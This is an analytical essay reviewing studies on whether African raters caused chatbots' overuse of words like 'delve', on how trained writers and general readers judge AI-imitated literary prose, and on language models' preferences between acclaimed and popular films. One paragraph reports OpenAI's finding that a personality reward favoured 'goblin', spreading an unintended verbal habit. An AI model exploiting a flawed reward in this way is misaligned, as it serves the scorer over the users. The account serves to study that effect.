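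The Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that chatbots may have learned to use "delve" from the workers who rate their answers. According to Willison's summary in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, companies such as OpenAI hire raters in countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low, and Nigerian formal writing has a slightly different vocabulary. If those raters chose answers that resembled their own formal English, chatbots would have picked up the word from them.

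This explanation is right only if educated Nigerians and Kenyans use such words more than other English speakers do, supplied preference data for these chatbots, and were more likely to choose an answer because it contained those words. The evidence for the first two points is thin. The best experiment on the third found a preference so slight that it may be due to chance.

### The overused words and Nigerian English

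Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first identified words that ChatGPT overuses. They searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the words it used significantly more often than the human authors had. Twenty-one words met both criteria, including "delves", "intricate", "underscores" and "realm". "Delves" appeared about 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, compared with 0.3 in real abstracts and 0.5 in Wikipedia.

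Juzek and Ward then looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of writing and speech from many countries. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. But most countries' samples total only about a million words, so a rare word might appear once or not at all.

A later count gives the theory a little support. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, counted pairs of adjacent words that included a form of "delve". There were 5 in about 400,000 pairs of Nigerian English and 22 in about 7 million pairs of American English, which makes the Nigerian rate about four times as high. However, each use of a word normally creates two pairs, so the Nigerian figure probably represents only two or three uses.

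Nigerian writers describe "delve" as familiar. In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, Túbọ̀sún suggests that Nigerians may use "delve" instead of "dive" and "panacea" instead of "solution" because of the magazine and its column "It Pays to Increase Your Word Power", but calls this conjecture.

### Whether Nigerian raters supplied the feedback

The Kenyans who labelled abusive text for OpenAI's filter did not choose between answers, and none of the three largest national groups among the surveyed InstructGPT contractors was African. Companies did hire raters in Nigeria. *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*, an Eco-Business article, quotes one and describes an American firm that usually hires graduates overseas. Nigerians also worked on Scale AI's platform Remotasks until March 2024, when they lost access along with Kenyans and Pakistanis. But this evidence does not establish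 whose models the Nigerians were rating.

Chooi used the loss of access as a natural experiment. Meta released its Llama 2 models eight months before the loss and Llama 3.1 four months after. Chooi inferred that Nigerians had rated answers for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, because Scale AI supplied many developers and Meta later bought 49 percent of the company. For each model, Chooi compared the version that had only been pretrained with the *tuned* version, which Meta had trained further to act as an assistant. The distances in the table range from 0, for identical frequencies of word pairs, to 1, for no word pairs in common. The last column counts the word pairs containing "delve" among roughly 240,000 in the output.

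| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Pairs with "delve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, pretrained | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 1 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 12 |

Chooi concluded that tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. This is true only relative to American English, because tuning moved both models further from both varieties. Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian sample than from the American one, and Llama 3.1 did the reverse, but the differences are a few thousandths on a scale of 0 to 1. The two samples may also contain different kinds of writing.

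The tuned Llama 2 favoured "it is" and "is not", while the tuned Llama 3.1 favoured the contraction "it's". Chooi connects this with research that describes formal English as a sign of learning in Nigeria. Meta may also have changed the example answers it used in training, which could have had the same effect. The use of "delve" does not support the theory, since the model that presumably had no Nigerian raters used it more often. Chooi considers the counts too small to settle the matter.

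### Vocabulary before and after tuning

The raters' choices can explain the overused words only if models began overusing them after pretraining. Juzek and Ward first tested this indirectly, by measuring how predictable ChatGPT's abstracts were to Llama 2. The abstracts were about as predictable as human ones to the pretrained version, but clearly more predictable to the tuned version. This suggests that tuning moves different companies' models towards a similar style. However, the test does not isolate particular words, and the tuned version of Llama 3 showed almost no such gap.

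In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) counted words directly. They gave the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.2, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. The table shows some of the largest increases, in uses per million words.

| Word | Pretrained | Tuned |
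|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |

The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list included 28 of the 32 words earlier researchers had identified as typical of chatbots. It also included some words by accident, such as "radar", which was the topic of a few abstracts.

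This is good evidence that something in tuning produces the overuse, but weaker evidence that raters' choices do, because tuning has several stages. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, before training it on preference data. Juzek and Ward set this first stage aside on the grounds that researchers had not linked it to overused words.

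*The One-Word Census* (2026) has since provided one such link. It tested an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, after each stage of training, asking it about 200 times per stage to pick a word. The pretrained version never answered "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14 percent. Its share fell to 7 percent after training on preference data and to 2 percent after a final round of reinforcement learning. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million example answers. Picking a single word is an unusual task, and two smaller models never chose "serendipity", so this does not show where "delve" came from. It does show that we cannot tell which stage was responsible by comparing only the first and last versions of a model.

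A reward can also create a verbal habit that doesn't come from any dialect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and OpenAI found that the reward designed for that personality usually gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit then spread to ordinary answers, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training examples. OpenAI attributed the problem to the reward and did not mention raters.

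The overuse extends beyond English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news articles with human text. A verb meaning "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). A preference learned from English-speaking raters could carry over into other languages through translation, but a general tendency to write carefully would give the same result.

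### Two experiments on what people choose

Juzek and Ward tested twice whether people prefer texts with the overused words. In the first experiment, published in 2024, they showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts of the same paper. They had told ChatGPT to put at least three of the words in one abstract and none in the other. When "delve" was in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the words about 58 percent of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the words about 52 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Forcing the words into an abstract may also have made it worse.

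The second experiment, published in 2025, had better materials. Juzek and Ward gave the tuned Llama the keywords of 50 abstracts and had it write 500 versions of each. They kept those of 90 to 110 words and discarded any with "delve" or the other best-known chatbot words. They scored each remaining text by how much it used words that tuning had made common, then selected 30 pairs with very different scores, averaging 7.2 for one version and 1.7 for the other.

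Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people to resemble the raters whom developers hire in poorer countries. The recruits came from countries where English is widely used, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Their average age was 30, and their pay averaged $15 an hour. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs and chose the version they "overall prefer". Juzek and Ward excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 percent of the time.

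Juzek and Ward called this preference highly significant, but their main test treated every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20 choices and each pair came up about 135 times. They also ran an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same estimate, 52.4 percent, but they tested whether that figure differed from zero instead of from 50 percent, which is the relevant comparison. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

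If the effect were real, raters could give a model a conspicuous habit through a preference too small for any of them to notice. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 are about 1.10. Under the rule that Slocum and colleagues proved, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the model's odds of writing the favoured version by about 2.6, and a weight of 0.01 would multiply them by almost 15,000.

Even a firm result would have left Hern's theory mostly untested. The experiment had no group of American or British participants, so it could not show that Africans like these words more than anyone else does, and none of its texts contained "delve".

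### Being told that one writes like a machine

African writers objected mainly to Graham's inference that a person who writes "delve" must be using a chatbot. Pulse quoted the Nigerian author Elnathan John, who invited doubters to "come to Nigeria" and complained that people who had been made to speak colonial languages better than the languages' owners were now hearing that nobody used such basic words in real life.

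The Nigerian novelist Michael Chukwudera recalled that schools in Nigeria set aside at least a week for vocabulary in almost every class. In *Artificial Intelligence, Neocolonialism, and the Politics of the English Language*, he thought calling Graham a racist went too far and preferred "neocolonialist", meaning someone who tries to make the rest of the world use English as he does. Túbọ̀sún similarly complained about people who insist that others speak English and then withhold approval of how they speak it.

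Olang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, describes sending a client a proposal and being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch". Olang traces the style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary-school leaving examination, for which pupils memorised lists of "wow words" and wrote "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Formal English had been the language of colonial administrators, and after independence it became "the new marker of class and sophistication", needed for university and office jobs.

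Bourdieu described French in Béarn similarly, but the African case involves two markets that rank words differently. A word that sounds educated to an examiner in Nairobi may sound pretentious, or machine-written, to an investor in California. Graham's preference for plain words is also a taste, and it recalls Bourdieu's observation that people at ease in a culture tend to find those who learned it from teachers pedantic.

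Olang and Túbọ̀sún attribute chatbots' style to the formal books and articles in their training text. An essay quoted in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (ayjay, 2025) offers a variant, that Nigerian usage entered through the web. These accounts explain where a model learned the words, but not why Llama used most of them so rarely before tuning. Pretraining and tuning may both have contributed. If tuning rewards answers that sound authoritative, a model may draw on the formal writing in its pretraining data.

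### Deference, polish or variety

If cultural goodwill explained the preference, raters would choose "underscore" over "show" because it sounds educated, whether or not they enjoyed reading it. Juzek and Ward suggest something similar, that rushed raters skimming text on an unfamiliar subject may take certain words as a sign of quality. But a professor short of time might do the same outside their own field, as a shortcut rather than out of deference to a higher culture.

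A preference for polished writing explains the result equally well and assumes less. The same model wrote both scientific abstracts in each pair, so participants were choosing between two formal texts. Some of the favoured words, such as "firstly" and "secondly", make an argument easier to follow and carry little prestige. Juzek and Ward also point out that raters tend to be young and that most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the preference could partly reflect the raters' age.

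Raters might also like variety. A person who sees "delve" in one answer may find it a pleasant change from "explore", without knowing that the model will use it in thousands of others. Tuned models do not have a wider vocabulary overall. *Lost in Sampling* (2026) estimated the share of words that models can still produce under various settings, and the average fell from 0.740 before tuning to 0.728 after, with some exceptions. This does not rule out a taste for variety among raters, because they judge answers one pair at a time.

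Educated Nigerians may also be choosing formal English with complete confidence rather than out of deference. For those who have written it since primary school, preferring it may be the legitimate taste of their own country's educated class. The experiment could not distinguish such a taste from cultural goodwill, because Juzek and Ward did not compare participants with different amounts of schooling or ask separately which text was better and which they would rather read.

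Participants were least impressed by the most conspicuous words. They chose the higher-scoring version in 46.6 percent of the pairs where it contained "nuanced", the word that had increased most, and in 54.5 percent of the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suspect that people had come to associate the word with AI, as the Indian participants may have done with "delve". By then such words were also spreading in speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an abrupt rise in "delve" and "meticulous" across some 740,000 hours of podcasts after ChatGPT's release. "Delve" may have lost its prestige by becoming too well known, as the *Blue Danube* had in Bourdieu's France. If so, experiments since 2024 cannot show what the word suggested to a rater in 2022.

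## Trained writers and general readers judging the same fiction

Juzek and Ward's experiments left open whether training in writing changes which text people choose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same literary passages to two groups. The first was 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) or were studying for one. The second was 516 general readers recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. These readers came from the United States or Britain, had college degrees and earned about $15 an hour, so they were probably closer to typical raters than the MFA readers were.

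The researchers wanted to know whether AI imitations could compete with authors' books, a question that matters in copyright law, and did not set out to study class.

### Imitating fifty authors

The MFA writers first wrote the human passages, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Annie Ernaux or Kazuo Ishiguro, in up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received twenty extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. Three writers imitated each author, for a total of 150 passages. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages from the same instructions.

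Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. The question listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria. In a separate task they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The MFA readers judged their fellow writers' work but never their own.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on everything that author had published. They then had GPT-4o correct slips in grammar and logic in the output before anyone read it.

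The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the AI passage, with the approximate share of choices it won in brackets.

| Question and type of model | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Closer in style, prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

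MFA readers chose the fine-tuned AI passage as better written 57.8 percent of the time. The odds of that choice are the chance that they made it divided by the chance that they did not, which is 0.578/0.422, or 1.37. The odds that they chose the human passage are 0.422/0.578, or 0.73. Dividing the AI odds by the human odds gives an odds ratio of about 1.87, where a ratio above 1 favours AI.

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and makes preferences look stronger than they were. MFA readers chose human writing about 73 percent of the time, or less than three to one, but their odds ratio of 0.13 could be read as a preference of about eight to one.

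Results also varied among the prompted models. MFA readers chose Claude's passages 43 percent of the time, close enough to half that chance could explain the gap. They chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19 percent of the time. General readers chose GPT-4o's passages 62 percent of the time. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI text, close to the general readers' result for the prompted models.

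Most MFA readers preferred the human passages to those from the prompted models, while most general readers preferred the models'. The makeup of a rater pool matters most when majorities split like this. If preference data combined both groups, the human passages would win overall only if MFA readers made more than about a quarter of the choices.

### Agreement and cliché

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement within each group with *kappa*, which is

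(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between readers, equals 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. On the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. If readers choose each of two options equally often overall, these values mean two MFA readers would agree about 70 percent of the time and two general readers about 54 percent.

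A kappa of 0.08 means that one general reader's choice barely helps predict another's on the same pair. Their choices were not random, however, since as a group they clearly leaned towards AI. Pooling their judgments makes up for much of the disagreement. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average from that of single judgments, gives about 0.62 for the 19 general readers who judged each pair and 0.68 for the three MFA readers. A developer with enough untrained raters could therefore identify a fairly stable group preference despite low agreement between individuals.

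After fine-tuning, agreement on quality among MFA readers rose to 0.67, although they favoured the AI passages only 58 percent of the time. They mostly agreed on which of two passages was better, but their choices were split between AI and human writing, so they were judging by more than whether a machine wrote the text.

Cliché explains part of their dislike of the prompted passages. The researchers had a language model list possible clichés in each passage, and two of them independently marked the real ones. They then calculated what percentage of the passage's words were in phrases both had marked. They also scored each passage with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

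MFA readers were less likely to choose a passage from a prompted model if Pangram, an AI detector, gave it a high score. Cliché accounted for 16.4 percent of this relationship. After fine-tuning, the share fell to 1.3 percent, indistinguishable from zero. General readers did not penalise text that Pangram recognised as AI, and they were slightly more likely to choose it when it came from a prompted model.

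Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz shows what MFA readers objected to. In it, a man whose fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her clings to memories "like a life raft in a sea of your own making". One MFA reader complained that the passage tells readers what to conclude, whereas Díaz and the human imitator give details and leave the conclusions to readers.

### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed readers' written explanations for their choices. Their results are not an independent replication, because they used the same experiment and the same 28 writers, with 131 college-educated general readers. They also counted the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual choices. With prompted models, MFA readers preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs, and general readers in 44 percent, which is not clearly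 different from an even split. After fine-tuning, MFA readers preferred the AI passage in 62 percent of pairs and general readers in 69 percent. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, though it was in the larger sample.

General readers most often praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. MFA readers wrote more about the narrator's voice, imagery and sentence structure, and supported their points with quotations more often. One general reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences.

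Sometimes the two groups gave different reasons for the same choice. An MFA reader and a general reader both preferred the fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson. The MFA reader praised the rhythm of its anaphora, the repetition of a phrase or pattern at the start of successive clauses. The general reader called the imitation "very poetic" and described one of its images as beautiful.

In another example, two MFA readers compared imitations of Ernaux in which a girl from a modest family watches a richer one in a restaurant. One version stated that the narrator's working-class origins were written on her face. In the other, she watches the rich girl eat and remarks, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was." Both readers preferred the second version, and one found the first condescending. Bourdieu would have recognised this preference for style over plain statement, but the readers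 also had a literary reason for it, since the yogurt detail leaves something to work out.

### Inferring what each reader values

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the opposite. They combined five public datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers. They began with the idea that a reader's verdict is a weighted sum of a story's features:

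U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is a measurable feature of the story, and each w is the importance a particular reader gives it. The 17 features included sentence length, reading difficulty, range of vocabulary, variety of topics, swings in mood and how predictable the text was to a language model.

To estimate the weights, Marco and colleagues combined each reader's ratings of a story into one score. For every pair of stories that a reader had scored differently, they subtracted one story's features from the other's. They then trained a separate program for each reader to predict from these differences which story had the higher score. They used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, because it predicted better than a simple weighted sum. They estimated each feature's weight by how much it helped the forest separate the preferred story from the other.

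They sorted the 101 sets of weights into two clusters without using information about who the readers were. One cluster was mostly lay readers, who gave the most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, who gave the most weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of mood. Literature students were spread across both.

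The weights measure how much a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader wants more or less of it, so Marco and colleagues also looked at the average features of the stories each group favoured. Lay readers favoured long, elaborate sentences in text that was still easy to read. Experts favoured stories that were less cheerful, varied more in mood and had looser connections between sentences.

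These profiles resemble Bourdieu's contrast between agreeable content and attention to form. But each dataset had only one kind of reader, and the human writers also differed between datasets. The table shows how often readers preferred AI text in four of the five datasets.

| Readers | Human texts | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Stories by writing students | 23.0% |
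| 6 critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

The most expert readers were also comparing AI with the most accomplished human writers, and the AI models differed as well, so expertise may not be why these readers judged the AI writing less favorably.

The same problem affects the profiles. A feature gets a high weight only if it helps separate the stories a reader likes from the others in that dataset. If *New Yorker* stories differ from AI stories mainly in mood, then mood will seem to matter to anyone who prefers *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by giving both groups the same pairs, so their study is the better evidence that training matters.

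### How far experts agree

Bourdieu's theory predicts that people trained in a field will agree with one another more than outsiders do. The MFA readers did agree with one another far more than the general readers did. But they were all between 25 and 35, came from a few similar programmes and received $75 for every ten judgments of quality, which may have made them more careful.

Experts in other settings often agree much less. According to published figures compiled in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), kappa averaged 0.17 among academic peer reviewers across 48 studies. Seven experts rating argument quality reached at most 0.22 on *alpha*, a similar measure. Experts agreed much more when they classified unreliable narrators in fiction (kappas between 0.71 and 0.75), perhaps because that is closer to a question of fact.

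Agreement also depends on how different the texts are. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates judged 60 pairs of AI stories. Their average alpha was 0.07, about as low as the general readers' kappa. The researchers attribute the disagreement to different priorities, not carelessness, because most of the students showed a consistent link between one quality, such as engagement, and their overall choice. Both stories in each pair came from capable models, so they may also have differed little in quality. The students were unanimous on at least three pairs, but this is weak evidence of a shared standard, since random choices would produce about one unanimous verdict in 60 pairs.

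Given these comparisons, the MFA result supports the prediction only for one close-knit group. Bourdieu expected cultured groups to disagree with one another, but if his defenders count experts as similarly trained only when they agree, the prediction cannot be proved wrong. Researchers would need to define similar training in advance, for example by programme or reading list.

Bourdieu also expected experts to have trouble stating their criteria. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, a study of nine technical experts who had scored business proposals. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. However, the experts described their criteria only after scoring the proposals, and a better model might have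 made more use of the descriptions.

The MFA readers seem to have been more articulate. In several published examples, readers who made the same choice also gave the same reason, and sometimes quoted the same line. The researchers selected these examples, so they may not be typical, but they don't support the idea that trained readers agree without knowing why. If writers can explain this much of their taste, they could also write some of it into rubrics.

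### Expertise or class

The experiment partly supports the prediction that people with more cultural capital favour restraint and attention to form. The passages in each pair had the same content, so readers were mainly comparing style, and those with literary training judged cliché and over-explanation much more harshly. But the prediction concerned people with and without degrees, and everyone in the experiment had gone to college or was a graduate student, so the difference it found was between specialists and other educated people.

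Neither paper reports the readers' family backgrounds. One MFA writer said in an interview that many American fiction writers come from relatively privileged families, but this was an impression. MFA writers probably have more cultural capital than most graduates, so a follower of Bourdieu could place them in a different fraction of the educated class. That would still not show a difference between classes. To test for one, researchers would have to add readers without degrees and record what everyone's parents did for a living. If readers without degrees chose much as the general readers did, literary training would explain the split better than class. If they favoured the prompted passages even more strongly, the results would show a gradient of the kind Bourdieu found for photographs.

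The general readers' choices also suggest that a pool full of graduates may not teach a model legitimate taste. The prompted passages had the outward signs of literature, such as solemn similes and lofty sentiments, but were easy to follow, which is closer to what Bourdieu called middlebrow. In his account, cultural goodwill often leads people to mistake accessible versions of high culture for the real thing. Readers can defer to legitimate taste only if they recognise it, and these readers had no authors' names to guide them. If most raters resemble them, a model could learn a style that many graduates find literary but trained writers find false.

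One result does not fit this interpretation well. General readers chose the fine-tuned passages even more often than the prompted ones, although the fine-tuned passages were closer to the styles of prize-winning authors. They evidently did not object to legitimate literature when it was fluent. No reader compared fine-tuned and prompted passages directly, so the experiment cannot show which kind general readers would have preferred.

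The wording of the question may also have favoured the prompted passages, because "coherence" and "fluency" are qualities of smooth, clear prose. Readers were asked which passage was better written, not which they would rather read, so it is unclear whether their choices reflect deference or enjoyment.

### Defending a standard or noticing more

There are two main explanations for the MFA readers' choices. One draws on Bourdieu, who used the word *field* for a sphere such as literature, whose members compete for standing and for the right to define good work. On this view, MFA programmes teach students what their field currently admires, and graduates then apply those standards as if they were simply good judgment. The other explanation is that studying prose improves perception, so trained readers notice faults that others miss.

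Some of the writers described their own education in terms close to Bourdieu's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after telling them which passages AI had written. One said that an MFA "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way", and that many students arrive having read the same books. Another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes. The standards have also changed over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who found that the slogan of writing programmes was "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and "Find your voice" in the following two decades. MFA readers used both ideas to justify their choices.

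The results after fine-tuning are better evidence for perception. The MFA readers agreed closely about passages that a leading detector could not identify as AI, and they often preferred these to passages by their own colleagues. Several were upset to learn this, and one felt "pretty horrified". They were clearly not just protecting fellow writers, but they may still have been defending their field's standards, because the fine-tuned model was trained on work by authors the field admires.

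Both explanations could be partly right, because noticing a cliché is different from minding it. A researcher can count how common a phrase is, but whether common phrases spoil a story is a matter of taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not ask the readers to identify clichés, so they cannot say whether general readers missed the clichés or noticed them and did not care.

A follow-up experiment could ask both groups to mark clichés before choosing the passage they prefer. If general readers missed the clichés but changed their choices once someone pointed them out, much of the difference between the groups would come from what they notice. If general readers marked the same phrases as MFA readers and still preferred the passage containing them, the groups would differ in what they value. To check whether general readers were just deferring to whoever corrected them, the researchers could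 also present harmless phrases as faults and see whether that changed as many choices.

Another test would use experts from different traditions, such as editors of romance novels and writers who trained outside the United States. If they made the same choices as the American MFA readers, the shared preference would be hard to attribute to one field's fashions. If each group favoured the writing it had been trained to admire, that would strengthen Bourdieu's explanation.

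## Language models choosing between acclaimed and popular films

Readers' choices can show what raters might teach a model, but not what a finished model has learned. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight finished models which of two films they preferred. Jee and Shaw use "preference" to mean a regular pattern in a model's answers, and don't claim that the model has taste. Film suits the question because critics and ticket buyers often disagree, and both leave records.

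### Two hundred films

Jee and Shaw drew the films from two lists. The website *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?* combines decades of critics' lists and ballots into a ranking of 1,000 films, and Box Office Mojo ranks films by worldwide ticket sales. Jee and Shaw used all 40 films that were on both lists, including *The Godfather* and *Spirited Away*. They added 80 acclaimed films that were only on the critics' list, such as *Pather Panchali*, and 80 hits that were only on the box-office list, such as *Cars 2*. The acclaimed films are much less widely seen, with a median of about 26,000 user votes on the film site IMDb, compared with 313,000 for the hits and 1.24 million for the films on both lists.

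Jee and Shaw tested eight language models, one large and one small from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. For each question, they gave the model two film titles with their years, asked "Which of these two films do you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. Each model made 20,000 choices, and they used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each film.

The table shows how often the first kind of film won, in percent.

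| Model | Acclaimed against hits | Both lists against hits | Both lists against acclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.3 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7 | 91.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 79.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.1 | 89.0 | 41.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.1 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 79.7 | 85.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 66.3 | 76.6 | 46.3 |

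All eight models chose acclaimed films over hits in most match-ups. If models simply favoured the films people write about most, the hits should have won. Across the models, the highest-scoring films were *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo*. Four of the five lowest were hits, including *The Angry Birds Movie*. But box-office success did little to lower the score of a film that critics also admired, so the models resembled omnivores more than strict snobs.

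The choices were also consistent. When Jee and Shaw asked the same question ten times, even the least consistent model gave its usual answer 96 percent of the time. Circular preferences, such as choosing one film over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first, occurred in 4 to 13 percent of the possible cases. Random choices would have produced them in 25 percent.

However, the acclaimed films and the hits also differ in language. Only 12 of the 80 acclaimed films are in English, compared with 69 of the hits. A model trained not to favour American culture might choose the foreign film whatever critics thought of it. Jee and Shaw later allowed for the films' age but not for their language.

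In each family, the larger model chose acclaimed films over hits more often than the smaller one, by 7 to 17.5 percentage points. Small models may have too little information about obscure films to rank them highly. If that were the whole explanation, size should make no difference to match-ups between hits and films on both lists, since even small models have plenty of information about those films. Size made no difference to these match-ups for OpenAI's and Mistral's models. But Anthropic's larger model also chose films on both lists over hits 11.5 points more often than its smaller one, and Alibaba's did so 8.5 points more often. Something besides information about obscure films must have changed with size in those two families, and the study could not identify it.

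### Fame and audience ratings

Jee and Shaw used regression to estimate how the three groups would compare if their films were equally old, well known and well liked by audiences. They measured how well known a film was by its number of IMDb votes, and how much audiences liked it by its average IMDb score. The table shows the gaps in standard deviations of the films' scores. The last column is the difference between the first two.

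| Held constant | Acclaimed minus both lists | Hits minus both lists | Acclaimed minus hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.22 | −1.19 | 0.97 |
| Age | −0.14 | −1.14 | 1.00 |
| Age and votes | 0.64 | −0.80 | 1.44 |
| Age, votes and audience rating | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.70 |

Acclaimed films score slightly below films on both lists, but well above them when the number of votes is held constant. Better-known films tend to score higher, and films on both lists have about 47 times as many votes as acclaimed ones, so being less known seems to lower acclaimed films' scores. Jee and Shaw also suggest, more tentatively, that commercial success may count slightly against a film that critics admire. Bourdieu thought people assert their tastes largely by rejecting other people's. But because the numbers of votes differ so much, the two groups probably contain few films that are equally well known, so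 the adjusted comparison relies on extending a trend beyond most of the data.

Audience rating was the strongest predictor in the full analysis. Each extra point on IMDb's ten-point scale was associated with a film scoring 0.71 standard deviations higher. The median rating was 8.3 for films on both lists, 7.8 for acclaimed films and 7.0 for hits. With ratings held constant, hits scored almost as high as films on both lists and trailed acclaimed films by about half as much as before. Much of the apparent bias against hits therefore reflects agreement with viewers, who also rated them lower.

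Ratings probably predict the models' choices so well for two reasons. First, people write favourably about films they like, so a model can learn from text how good a film's reputation is as well as how famous it is. Second, IMDb ratings come from people who chose to watch the film, and those who seek out a Bengali film from 1955 may have much the same taste as critics. If so, holding ratings constant removes some of the legitimate taste the study was trying to measure. If ratings mostly reflect ordinary enjoyment, the remaining gap of 0.70 is a better estimate of how far the models side with critics in particular.

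### Preferring and recommending

Jee and Shaw asked the four larger models the question in four ways. Three were about the model's own evaluation: which film it preferred, which it liked more and which was closer to its taste. The fourth asked which film it would recommend to a general audience.

A rank correlation equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings from the three evaluative wordings correlated with one another at about 0.85. Repeated runs of a single wording correlated about as highly, so changing "prefer" to "like more" made little difference. The recommendation ranking correlated with the evaluative ones at only about 0.3.

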